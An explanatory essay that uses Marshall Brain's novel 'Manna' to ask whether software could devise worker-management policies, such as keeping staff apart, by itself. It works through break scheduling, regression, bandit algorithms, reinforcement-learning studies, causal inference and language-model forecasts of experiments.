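# Could software optimise workers' behaviour on its own, and what would it need?

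## A software manager that keeps workers apart: the case and the question

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, drawing up rotas, monitoring staff and evaluating them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes economic research, asked employers about fifteen uses, from allocating schedules to tracking location and penalising poor performance. It notes that the tools are "not necessarily AI-powered". The European Parliament, in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), noted that these functions are often part of older software that companies already run.

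Most such software carries out instructions that people gave it. It is harder to say whether a program could work out on its own what would make workers more productive, and then impose it. Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003) made this question vivid by imagining a program that manages shop and restaurant staff so closely that some of them never meet a colleague. Brain was a science writer, the founder of the website How Stuff Works and an advocate of basic income. *Review of Marshall Brain, “Manna”* (Basic Income News, 2014) called the novel "essentially a thought experiment" about a society in which machines replace nearly all human labour, although in the early chapters they have replaced only the managers.

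### What the software in *Manna* does

Burger-G, an invented fast-food chain, has some restaurants that run perfectly and others that are chaotic. It pays a software consultant for a program to replace the managers. Version 1.0, called Manna, runs on a PC in the back corner of a restaurant in Cary, North Carolina. The program uses customer numbers from the tills to predict when the bins will fill and the toilets will need cleaning. It gets the names of the staff on shift from the time clock. Customers can press help buttons in the restroom, on the bins and beside the tills.

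From these inputs the program keeps a list of several hundred jobs and hands them out one at a time, through a synthesised voice in each worker's headset. When a simple position tracker in the headset registers that a worker has reached the restroom, the voice gives the first step (put the warning cone outside the door), then gives the next once the worker says "OK". Afterwards the program may send a second worker to inspect the cleaning. In the story, staff from head office do a good part of the early tuning, spending about three months in the restaurant fixing bugs and checking that the program covers everything. Worker performance nearly doubles over that time.

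Brain did not present any of this as a breakthrough. His characters regard Manna as "just a computer program running on a PC", and the invention that later drives the plot is computer vision, which lets robots take over the workers' jobs. Outside the fiction, in *Robotic Nation FAQ*, Brain also named vision as "the key limiter right now" on the spread of robots. He assumed, without arguing for it, that management needed no comparable advance. Parts of what he described have since appeared in real workplaces. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported that the chain was testing AI headsets in 500 US restaurants in early 2026. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has run a shop in San Francisco.

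The second chapter describes how workers are kept apart. The narrator's friend Brian works in a 200,000-square-foot discount supercentre, with about fifty employees in the building at any time. The headset directs him through the store aisle by aisle, six or eight miles a day by his estimate, while he straightens stock, counts rolls of masking tape, looks for spills and watches for shoplifters. On these routes he can go a whole shift without seeing another employee. Staff arrive at staggered times and take their breaks alone. The narrator then realises that the breaks at his own restaurant are staggered too.

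He asks why the program would do this. "I'm guessing that talking with co-workers wastes time," Brian answers, but he has not seen the code or met anyone who wrote it. Brain never tells the reader whether a programmer wrote a rule to keep staff apart or the program found in its records that staff who met each other got less done. Brain also doesn't establish that talking with co-workers wastes time, which is a matter for experiments.

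The software might also keep workers apart without taking talk into account. When the narrator shops in Brian's store, an employee walks past every two or three minutes wherever he stands. A route planner set only to spread fifty people evenly over that floor, at 4,000 square feet each, would send them down different aisles. A rota planner set only to keep the floor staffed would avoid sending two people on break together. Workers would then spend most of the day alone as a by-product of good coverage. A full shift without a single encounter hints at something stricter, but the text does not rule out this explanation.

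So the story describes the outcome but not its origin, which matters for judging whether such a system is plausible. If people wrote the rule, Manna shows only that software can carry out an unpleasant policy. If the program found the rule, the question is whether that would take new AI capabilities or only performance measurement and data mining, the search for statistical patterns in recorded data such as logs of work, location and output. The answer has some practical importance, because the European Parliament lists social isolation among the risks of algorithmic management, along with work intensification and loss of autonomy.

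### The loop from measurement to order

Any system that improves work by measurement, whether run by a computer or a person with a stopwatch, repeatedly measures, estimates, chooses a change, imposes it, and measures again. The objective is the quantity the system is set to raise or lower, such as items packed per hour. A lever is something the system can change, such as seating, break times, routes, targets, or written rules.

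Measuring requires a record of the objective and of the circumstances that might affect it. Tills record sales by the hour, and headset positions show who stood near whom. The recorded number is usually a proxy for what the employer values, and one can improve without the other. Version 4.0 of Manna times restroom cleaning and tells a worker that 4 minutes 10 seconds is too slow against an industry average of 3 minutes 30 seconds. A worker can beat that average by skipping the corners. The inspections by a second worker partly guard against this, but they take up that worker's time.

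In the estimating step, the system predicts how moving a lever would affect the objective. It needs variation in its records to do this, because data from a store that has always staggered its breaks can't show what shared breaks would do. It also needs protection against confounding, a misleading correlation between two things caused by a third that affects both. Shop staff probably chat most when the store is empty, which is also when they sell least. A program that simply compared chat with sales would find that sales fall as chat rises, even if chatting had no effect on sales. The usual remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns a treatment by chance so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to the treatment. A chain with hundreds of restaurants could stagger breaks in a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two halves after a month. Burger-G, the chain in *Manna*, had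 enough restaurants for such a trial, but Brain doesn't describe one.

To choose, the system needs a list of options and an estimate for each. If X is the set of available lever settings, Y(x) is the estimated value of output under setting x, and C(x) is the cost of that setting, the program picks the x in X that maximises Y(x) − C(x). With many workers and time slots, X becomes enormous and searching it takes a lot of computation, but this kind of problem is old and well understood. The formula assumes that Y is a causal estimate and that somebody has supplied the options in X.

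To impose the choice, the software needs a way to communicate with the workers, authority over them and a way to detect whether they comply. In the story, the headset provides most of this. It gives the order, times the walk from one point to another and warns workers who are slow. Those who are consistently slow lose their jobs.

Measuring again brings a new difficulty, because people react to the first round. Once Manna can dismiss staff for repeated lateness, workers who expect to be late again phone in and resign. Lateness then falls partly because those workers are no longer in the records. A program that credited the whole fall to improved habits would overestimate how well its rule worked. To avoid this mistake, it would have to track the people who left as well as those who stayed.

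People ran this loop long before software did. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor described a factory where more than 120 women inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings. A stopwatch study found that they spent much of the day idle or "talking and half working". The management seated them too far apart to talk conveniently and measured each woman's output as often as once an hour. Eventually, thirty-five women did the work of 120. Taylor attributed most of the gain to replacing women who were slow to perceive with women who were quick. Hours, rest breaks and pay had also changed, so we cannot tell from his figures how much the seating contributed.

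This closely resembles Brian's store, except that the women had four ten-minute breaks a day, when management encouraged them to walk about and talk. It matters more for the present question that a person had the idea. The stopwatch measured only times; somebody had to decide that talking was worth recording, and somebody had to think of moving the seats.

### Enforcing, optimising and devising

A program can contribute to the loop at three levels of autonomy. An enforcing program applies a rule that people wrote. An optimising program finds the best setting of the levers that people supply. A devising program proposes a lever or a rule that nobody supplied. In the notation above, an enforcing program has only one permitted x, an optimising program searches a given X, and a devising program adds something to X.

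When Manna dismisses workers, it is enforcing a rule. A friend of the narrator arrives late for the third time, works for half an hour, and then hears through his headset that he has lost his job under paragraph 12.1 of the employee manual. Somebody at Burger-G wrote that paragraph, and Manna can apply it with a time clock and a counter.

Staffing counts as optimising, because any restaurant manager would have named the number of workers on shift in advance as something to adjust. The program tracks trends in customer numbers and matches the rota to them, and from version 2.0 it can also telephone people to come in when a restaurant fills up. The car park was presumably on a list already too, although repainting it looks more like initiative because the program decides that the lines need paint, collects bids and hires a contractor in under ten seconds. The program bases its decision on customer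 surveys, a monthly inspector's report and questions to staff about the state of the car park.

Task times are harder to classify as enforcing or optimising because Brain doesn't say who sets the targets. If people at Burger-G set the target for cleaning a restroom, the warnings and dismissals that follow enforce it, but if the program tightens the target itself to see how fast staff can go, it is optimising.

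No feature of Manna is clearly a case of devising. The best candidate comes decades later in the story, when the narrator loses his job in education and Manna sends him to government housing. He says Manna "took the liberty to unplug me", but the robot that escorts him cites ordinance 605.12b, so even this apparent liberty has a written rule behind it.

The separation of workers could belong at any of the three levels. It is enforcing if a programmer wrote an instruction that no two employees may share an aisle. It is optimising if programmers gave the software control of routes and break times, and the settings that kept workers apart scored best. It is devising only if the program had no instruction or setting that concerned contact between workers, but inferred that talking takes up working time and made a rule to prevent it. Brian's working day would look the same in each case, so a worker's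 experience of a system is poor evidence of how capable it is. To judge that, one needs to know what its builders put in.

The line between optimising and devising also depends on how broad the supplied levers are. Suppose the builders let a program set every worker's position minute by minute. Its options then include solitary routes, although no one thought of them, and a plain search could find them without any concept of conversation. By the definitions above this is optimising, because people supplied the lever, though it might look like invention to the builders. A program that controlled only routes and breaks, however, could not issue a written ban on talking, because no setting of them amounts to one.

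There are three competing answers to whether a program could by itself arrive at a policy of keeping workers apart. One is that ordinary data mining would find the policy, without any new AI, if the program had logs of location and output and control over routes and breaks. Another is that this would work for controls that people supply, but that devising a rule nobody listed takes more, such as a model with general knowledge of how people behave at work. The last is that the limits are whether an employer can record what it actually values and whether staff and managers will go along with the result, so a cleverer program would change less than one might expect.

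## The view that data mining and performance measurement are enough

A program could suppress conversation at work without any representation of what a conversation is. The view that ordinary data mining would be enough to keep workers apart relies on this point. The argument has no single author, but Ben Waber, then head of a company that measures office behaviour with sensor badges, came nearest to it in *Augmenting Social Reality in the Workplace* (MIT Technology Review, 2013). At the MIT Media Lab he had built two desks separated by a plexiglass wall with a motorised blind in it. Every few days or weeks the blind changed position overnight, depending on whether the researchers wanted the people on either side to talk. He also imagined a coffee machine on wheels that would park between two groups until badge data showed the right people talking, and then move on.

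Waber mostly wanted more conversation, and in his examples a person decides who should talk to whom. But the same blind could keep two people apart. His badges recorded who was speaking to whom, and in what tone, without having to interpret the words.

The fuller argument has to be reconstructed, mostly from research on scheduling and machine learning. Software could separate workers as a side effect of pursuing another goal, such as keeping the floor staffed. It could also estimate from its records that certain people get less done near each other, and move them apart.

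### Breaks that never overlap

Suppose 20 people work an eight-hour shift and each gets one 15-minute break. The breaks total 5 hours, so they all fit into the shift one after another, with 3 hours to spare.

Whether a scheduler would arrange the breaks this way depends on its objective. If it maximises total hours worked, every timetable is equally good, because the breaks take up 5 hours wherever they fall. But employers usually worry about moments when, say, three people are away and a queue builds up. Let b(t) be the number of workers on break in quarter-hour t. A scheduler that protects coverage minimises the largest b(t). Since there are 20 breaks and 32 quarter-hours, that minimum is 1, so everyone takes a break alone and at least 19 people are always on the floor. If two friends shared a break, the floor would drop to 18, and the program would reject that timetable because it has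 no variable for friendship or talk to weigh against the lost coverage.

This result holds under realistic rules about breaks. *An Efficient Algorithm to the Integrated Shift and Task Scheduling Problem* (2022) deals with staff who may not take a break in the first 90 minutes and must work at least 90 minutes between breaks. With three breaks in a nine-hour shift, these rules allow 260 break patterns and, across 48 starting times, 12,480 schedules a day, each defined only by its times. In the 20-worker example, a ban on breaks in the first 90 minutes leaves 26 quarter-hours, and a matching ban at the end of the shift leaves exactly 20, one for each worker. Longer breaks make more difference, because half-hour lunches taken one at a time would need 10 hours, which is longer than the shift, so some people would have to eat together. The scheduler would still choose who ate together from the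 times alone, so friends would share a lunch only by chance.

None of this needs recent AI. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) describes shift scheduling as meeting demand while placing breaks to comply with labour rules, and traces models of break placement to 1990. *An Overview of a Break Assignment Problem Considering Area Coverage* (2021) cites a break-scheduling system for supervisory staff from 2010.

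Breaks also kept people apart in this way in a real workplace, a large American bank's call centre that Waber (2011) studied in *Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes*. Staff worked in teams of about 20, and each member of a team had a separate 15-minute break so that the bank didn't have to shift many calls to other teams. Friends therefore had few chances to spend a break together, and Waber thought that this made it very hard for close groups to form. By then the bank had more than 10,000 call-centre employees and could move calls between teams easily, so the original reason mostly no longer applied, but the timetable had stayed. Nobody seems to have wanted the isolation, and the executives in charge suspected that it was bad for their staff.

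This is the best-supported part of the view, because the method is old and the outcome has already happened. But it explains only a limited kind of separation. A coverage scheduler would not respond if two people stood chatting in an aisle, and in a team of 40 it would have to let some breaks overlap. To single out particular pairs, a program needs some estimate of how much being together reduces their work.

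### Estimating the cost of a neighbour

In a hypothetical warehouse, packers handle 100 items an hour when they sit apart from their friends and 94 when they sit beside one. Half of all working hours are spent beside a friend. The gap is about the size that the economist Sangyoon Park found in a field experiment at a seafood-processing plant.

A program can recover the gap with a regression, a standard method for estimating how one recorded quantity varies with others:

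items(i, t) = a + b × friend(i, t) + error

Here items(i, t) is the number of items that packer i handles in hour t, and friend(i, t) is 1 if the packer spends that hour beside a friend and 0 otherwise. The program finds the a and b that minimise the sum of squared errors, which a spreadsheet can do. With one yes-or-no variable, a is the average for hours apart (100) and b is the difference between the two averages (−6). An analyst would normally add terms for the time of day and the type of goods, and a separate baseline for each packer so that the comparison is between a person's own hours.

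Collecting enough data wouldn't take long. Say a packer's hourly count varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 items. With n hours split evenly between the two conditions, the standard error of b is 30/√n. Twenty packers working eight hours each provide 160 hours of data a day, so after one day the standard error is about 2.4 items, too large for a reliable estimate. After 20 working days it is about 0.5, which puts the loss at 6 items, give or take 1. However, the seating must actually cause the slowdown. If supervisors tended to put friends together on slow shifts, confounding could make the program overestimate the loss.

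The program then uses the estimate to choose where packers sit. If H is the number of packer-hours that people spend beside a friend each day, the day's output is 100 × 160 − 6 × H. H is now 80, so the warehouse packs 15,520 items a day. The program looks for the seating with the smallest H. If it reduces H to zero, output rises to 16,000, a gain of 480 items or 3.1 per cent, which is roughly what five more hours of labour would produce.

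Twenty packers can sit in a row in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, far too many to check. The program can instead start from any order, swap two packers whenever the swap separates more pairs of friends than it brings together, and repeat this from several starting orders. There will often be an order in which no two friends sit side by side. By a standard theorem of graph theory, one always exists if no packer has more than nine friends among the other nineteen.

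Somebody would still have to fill in the regression's friendship column, but the program could do without it by estimating a separate effect for every pair of packers. Twenty packers make 190 pairs, and a row of 20 seats puts 19 pairs side by side, so ten well-chosen seatings would bring every pair together once. One day per seating gives 16 packer-hours for each pair and a standard error of nearly 4 items. That is too large to detect a loss of 6 items with any confidence, but running all ten seatings four times, over 40 working days, would halve it.

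The program would then have a table of 190 numbers, most of them near zero and some near −6. It could use this table to decide where people sit without any data on friendships or conversations, although a supervisor who read the table might recognise who was friends with whom. The program would also separate some people needlessly. With 190 comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, it would flag nine or ten pairs by chance even if nobody affected anybody else.

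Waber ran a regression of this general kind on the bank's records. For 68 employees, he compared average call time with how tightly knit each person's circle of contacts was, as measured by the badges, adjusting for stress and gender. The average call took 263 seconds, and an increase of one standard deviation in tightness was associated with calls about 21 seconds shorter. Waber acknowledged that this was a correlation, but a program that treated it as causal would have brought people together. The method therefore has no bias towards isolation, and whether it brings people together or separates them depends on the sign of b in a particular workplace.

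### Trying out seatings

The packers' program so far learns from old records, which may not contain the arrangement it needs to evaluate. A contextual bandit can try missing arrangements by experimenting while the work goes on. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines must divide the coins between finding out which pays best (exploration) and playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation). "Contextual" means that the best choice may depend on circumstances the program can observe before choosing.

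Each morning in the warehouse, the program would read the context, such as the number of orders and who is on shift. It would choose a seating plan from its list, record the day's output, and update its estimate for that plan in that context. Over time, its estimates might show that separating friends raises output on quiet days and makes no difference on busy ones.

One common rule scores each option by its average result plus a bonus, which is larger the fewer times the program has tried it. If daily totals swing by about 500 items for reasons unrelated to seating, then after t days a seating used on n of them could get the score

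average + 500 × √(2 ln t / n)

Suppose that after ten days the old mixed seating has averaged 15,520 items over eight days, while a seating that separates friends has averaged 15,450 over two unlucky days. A program that followed only the averages would return to the mixed seating and might never correct the mistake. The scoring rule adds a bonus to each average, giving the mixed seating 15,520 + 379 = 15,899 and the separated one 15,450 + 759 = 16,209, so the program tries separation again. The bonuses shrink as the days accumulate, so the choice eventually depends on the averages.

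Researchers have already designed bandit algorithms to manage labour. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2018) describes a program that assigns data-labelling tasks to online workers, some of whom know sports teams while others know cosmetics brands. The program first gives everybody a few tasks of each type and counts how often each person disagrees with the majority. It then picks workers at random, but the odds of picking a person for a type of task fall exponentially with the number of their disagreements on that type. The paper proves a limit on how much worse the program does than someone who knew the best worker for each type from the start. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the limit on the average loss per task shrinks as the work goes on.

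Lee, Chao and Duenyas (2026), in *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization*, applied the idea to keeping or replacing temporary staff. A firm needs a fixed number of workers from a larger pool but doesn't know how productive each one is. It pays a fee for every replacement and may have to wait before the new person can start. The program uses production data to decide when to replace workers and which ones. This automates the kind of selection that Taylor credited with most of the gain among the bicycle-ball inspectors. The program beat the alternatives, but it was tested only in numerical experiments, so nobody yet knows how a workforce would react to it.

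A seating bandit would use the same method to choose between seatings. Its main practical weakness is that it is slow. Trying a hundred seatings for several days each would take more than a year, so the program would need to combine the bandit with something like the table of pairs to predict how a seating will do before anyone sits in it.

### Finding rules in records of work

Software can produce rules for workers as well as timetables and seating plans. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes a program that turns records of work into one-line tips, and tests it on a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a virtual chef, sous-chef and server, and tries to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef takes 4 steps to cook a burger and 6 to plate one, while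 the server takes 12 to cook and 1 to plate.

The program starts with logs of people playing without advice and concentrates on the weakest quarter of players. It trains a neural network to play well by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the results are scored. From this it estimates Q(s, a), the score to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards. For each candidate tip, it goes back through the logged decisions, substitutes the tip's action wherever the tip applies, leaves the other decisions unchanged, and adds up the values of Q. It then selects the tip with the highest total. This calculation doesn't account for players who follow a tip facing somewhat different situations later. Testing every tip in a separate trial would have captured that effect, but would have taken far more resources.

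Bastani and colleagues then recruited new players online and randomly assigned them to receive no tip, the program's tip, the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, or a tip from a simpler program that favoured the moves an expert makes most often. The version with the full staff had 1,317 players, and the version where the chef leaves after two rounds had 1,011.

With the full staff, the program's tip was "Chef should never plate". Players who saw it needed an average of 22.99 steps in the last round (22.99 is the figure in the paper's appendix; it is 22.5 in the main text), compared with 23.86 for players without a tip. The best possible result is 20 steps, which 35 per cent of players with this tip reached, compared with 24 to 29 per cent in the other conditions. In the version without the chef, the tip was "Server should cook twice". Players who saw it needed 37.1 steps,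 compared with 37.8 without a tip. The best possible result in this version is 34 steps, which 19 per cent of them reached, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in any other condition.

The average gains are small, about 4 per cent and 2 per cent on the appendix figures. The tip about the server is better evidence for the view, because the program found something that the people who produced the logs had mostly missed. The tip looks wrong because the server is the slowest cook in the kitchen. Experienced players most often recommended that the server cook once, and their next most common recommendation was that the server never cook.

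The simpler program did badly in the same test. Its tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was part of perfect play, but players who saw it did worse than players with no tip, probably because it concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to gain much. So if "data mining" means spotting what good performers often do, the experiment is evidence against the view. The successful program estimated how much each change would help, which required a game that a computer could play thousands of times. A warehouse has no such simulator, although Bastani and colleagues suggest that the records of the best workers could be used instead.

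Players also didn't obey at once. They followed the tip chosen by other people more readily than "Server should cook twice", though compliance with the latter more than doubled over four rounds as they tried it out. If an employer made such a tip an order, workers' scepticism would no longer be a check on bad tips.

### Learning who should deal with whom

The kitchen program gave advice about tasks. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), software influenced which people were in contact with each other, which is closer to the case of Brian's store. Sixteen people played a game for real money on a network of links. In each of 15 rounds, a player could cooperate, which cost 0.05 units of capital per linked neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, or defect, which cost nothing. Everyone does best if all cooperate,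 but each player is tempted to gain from the others' cooperation without contributing. Each round, a program called a social planner recommended links to make or break, and the players accepted or refused.

McKee and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning on simulated players, which they had modelled on records of real players' behaviour. Training ran for up to 50 million simulated rounds, far more than human groups could have supplied. They then tested the planner on human groups and compared it with three alternatives.

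| How the links changed | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 176 (11) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 (13) | 57.0% |
| Written rule that clusters cooperators | 176 (11) | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% |

Cooperation had started at about 70 per cent across the four conditions, so only the trained planner raised it. The written rule followed earlier work by Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. They had programmed bots by hand to reshape links, and cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent in their own experiments. People can therefore design good policies of this type too, and the trained planner is interesting because it found a different one.

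The written rule separates defectors from cooperators, which protects the cooperators and punishes the defectors. The trained planner almost always recommended linking pairs of cooperators and unlinking pairs of defectors. Early in the game it often connected defectors to cooperators, but later it became more protective of cooperators. Defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. They still earned at least as much as cooperators, yet the groups kept cooperating, which the usual explanation in terms of punishment would not have predicted. The amount of contact doesn't explain it either, because cooperation fell when McKee and colleagues tried planners that created at least as many links without regard to how people had played.

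The planner thus learned, in part, to keep certain people apart. It acted only through the links between them and had no access to anything they said. If it had been scored on items packed instead of success in the game, the same method could in principle have learned to separate friends. The game is a much easier setting than packing work, though, because it records every choice perfectly and is over in half an hour.

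McKee and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner using only the players' choices and the round number. For a link between a cooperator and a defector, it recommended breaking the link with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In another test with 224 people, the rule worked about as well as the neural network. A company might therefore need machine learning to find a policy but only a small table to run it, so workplaces without AI could use a policy found elsewhere.

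### Who supplied the levers?

The main objection to this view is that in every one of these cases people devised the options, and the program only optimised within them. Programmers gave the break scheduler its time slots and the bandits their lists of workers. Bastani and colleagues decided that a tip would say which worker should do which task, and how often. They report that a list of 13 or 14 tips included every tip this format allowed, plus a few of other kinds. McKee and colleagues decided that the planner could change only links.

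Measurement had the same limit long before computers. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor described 26 years of experiments on cutting metal, of which he and his colleagues recorded between 30,000 and 50,000. The experiments produced a slide rule that a machinist who knew no mathematics could use to find the right cutting speed in less than half a minute. Machinists didn't have to understand steel to use it, but the engineers had already worked out which twelve variables mattered.

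The objection carries little weight against the particular policy in *Manna*, though, because that policy requires no invention. A program that controls where 20 people sit can already choose from 190 instructions of the form "keep these two apart", one for each pair. Control over break times or walking routes gives it the same options. Employers can hand these controls to software for ordinary reasons, such as coverage or walking distance, without thinking about whether workers will talk to each other. Wartzman (2015), in *Your next manager may be a machine*, described a start-up's software that synchronised coffee breaks so that chosen employees would meet. The same control could just as easily be used to keep them from meeting.

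Somebody has to decide to record who is near whom, but a warehouse that tracks workers' positions to plan routes already has that information. From the position logs, a program can compute the distance between every pair of workers in every hour and test whether those distances correlate with output, without anyone suggesting that it matters who works near whom.

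## The view that inventing new measures takes more than data mining

The packers' program could separate friends because people had given it control of the seats and a log of where everyone sat. Suppose instead that the warehouse would gain most by banning talk at the benches and, in return, giving packers two extra ten-minute breaks in which they can talk freely. The program couldn't produce this rule by rearranging seats, so it would be devising if it came up with the rule unprompted. The argument that devising takes more than data mining has four premises, each of which this example illustrates.

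A program first has to think of the trade. An optimising program can't, because it only searches the options that people gave it. A program that devises measures also needs terms to express the rule. The warehouse log has columns for packer, hour, seat and items, but none for talk or for exceptions such as shouting a warning about a forklift. Next, the program has to predict the result. Nobody has worked under the rule yet, so a column marking the hours when it applied would contain only zeros, and a regression couldn't estimate the rule's effect from that. Finally, the program has to carry out the rule among people who react to it. Packers may whisper, slow down in protest or leave, and records from before the rule contain none of these reactions.

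Finding patterns in logs is not enough to secure any of the four. Felin and Holweg's management theory paper *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) defended a general version of this view. They argued that AI makes predictions from data, whereas people reason from theories about causes, and that a theory lets people intervene in the world and run experiments that produce new data. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. Before anyone had flown, there were no records of successful flights to learn from.

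### Why a pattern in the logs can mislead

The third premise is the easiest to make exact. In a second imaginary warehouse, packers handle 90 items in a quiet hour and 100 in a busy one, no matter who they sit beside. Half of all hours are quiet. Supervisors care less about seating when there is little to do, so friends sit together in 80 per cent of quiet hours and 20 per cent of busy ones.

Of the hours that packers spend beside a friend, 80 per cent are quiet, so the average output in those hours is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 92 items. Of the hours they spend apart, 80 per cent are busy, so the average is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 100 = 98. The simple regression would return b = −6, as it did in the first warehouse, where friends did slow each other down. Separating all the friends, which added 480 items a day there, would add nothing here. A longer log would make the estimate more precise but would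 not correct it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory around this distinction. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), he separated questions of association, such as what output to expect when we see friends together, from questions of intervention, such as what output to expect if we seat them together. He writes the first as P(y | x) and the second as P(y | do(x)). His own example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Past sales alone can't settle this, because customers may react differently than they did when the price was high for other reasons.

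If the log records which shifts were quiet, the program can correct the error without an experiment. It compares packers within quiet hours and within busy hours, then weights the two results by how common each kind of hour is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Here z is the type of shift. Adjusting for it gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 for packers beside a friend, and also 95 for packers apart. But the program has to identify z as the variable to adjust for, and the log has to contain it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that without assumptions about causes, observational data almost always leave the effects of actions undetermined. In the two warehouses, for example, both logs show a gap of 6 items, but only one of the gaps is causal.

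The other remedy is to assign seats at random. If a coin toss determines each hour whether a packer sits beside a friend, the packer spends about half of the quiet hours and half of the busy hours beside one. Both averages are then near 95, and the false effect disappears. With the same hourly variation as before, 20 working days would be enough to bring the estimate within about one item of zero.

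Testing causes by experiment is an old statistical method. Researchers were randomising farm trials in the 1920s, and large employers already do the same with staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how Alibaba split 5,940 new customer-service workers by ID number in early 2024 and gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks, while the others had none. A bandit algorithm that tries out seating plans also intervenes, and Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly list reinforcement learning under "doing" and ordinary pattern-finding under "seeing". So causal testing never needed a breakthrough in AI, provided that a person had chosen what to test. Older software had no way to decide that talk was worth testing, or to suspect that quiet shifts explained the pattern.

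### Ideas, and words to put them in

Besides causal testing, software that invents new measures would need to generate ideas without a fixed list of options, perceive behaviour that its data doesn't record, plan and remember over months, and judge what law and custom allow.

Before large language models, programs generated ideas by recombining parts that people had supplied. The kitchen program of Bastani and colleagues could produce a tip that surprised its users, but only in the form "this worker should do this task so many times", so it could not have proposed a second stove. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, including a century of writing on management, and can propose any rule that can be stated in a sentence. A current chatbot asked how to raise output in a packing hall will offer a dozen measures in a few seconds, several of which the warehouse's own software has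 no setting for.

Felin and Holweg would object that this is recombination too, on a larger scale. That objection is strong where the measure would be new to everyone, as powered flight was, but much weaker where it is new only to the program's builders, which is all that devising requires. In 1911, Taylor published his account of moving the ball inspectors' seats apart. A model that proposes keeping packers apart may be repeating his idea, but the proposal would separate them just as well.

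Perception has changed in a similar way. With Waber's badges, a person had to decide which signals to record and what they meant. Speech recognition and a language model can now turn an hour of conversation into text and sort it into categories that somebody describes in plain English, such as "about the job" and "about anything else". The model can also suggest the categories. It is unclear how well this works in a loud hall with several people talking at once, and the errors would probably affect quiet speakers and people with unfamiliar accents more. Still, the old obstacle, that software had no concept of gossip at all, has gone.

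### Forecasting how people will respond

An experienced supervisor can guess how packers would respond to the trade before trying it, but software that relied only on the warehouse's records could not, because those records contain only a column of zeros for it. Language models add evidence from outside the warehouse, and researchers have measured how accurate the models' guesses are.

In a *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would answer under each condition and used the difference between conditions as its forecast. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, including for studies that appeared after the model's training data ended. On 15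 very large studies that each compared many treatments, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. However, the predicted effects were too large, around twice the real ones according to Bickley, an economist commenting on the work. He also noted that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models predict the size of effects better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could fairly be tested on only the latest 862 questions, and its median error on those was 0.053 standard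 deviations. If a packer's hourly count has a standard deviation of 15 items, that is an error of 0.8 items, which is small compared with a loss of 6. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or 1.2 items, so the model was accurate partly because most treatments in economics have little effect. The model's stated ranges of uncertainty were also roughly right, which would help a program decide which ideas to test and which to drop. But researchers had thought of every treatment and written it up, and the forecasts were better when the write-up was longer.

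Models may be worse at forecasting what people do than what they say. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a trial of 11 messages about climate change. Individual answers looked nearly as realistic as those from a simple regression. But the estimated effects of the messages were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regression's error, and the errors were larger for actions than for opinions. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in one model's simulated data. A program that asked simulated packers about the trade might therefore get believable answers but a poor forecast of how many items they would pack. Li and Ji used three small models that were already dated when they published, so the result is more useful as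 a warning about the method than as a measure of what current models can do.

Training a model specifically on behaviour may reduce the problem. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data that included 1.4 million individual decisions. Its effect sizes in simulated social science experiments had 82 to 94 per cent less error.

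Rules for a workforce raise two further difficulties. One is that they concern groups and norms. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were much harder to predict. A ban on talking to colleagues surely touches on norms. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers experiments that included group decisions on foreign policy. Its simulated participants got the direction of the effects right but could misjudge their size.

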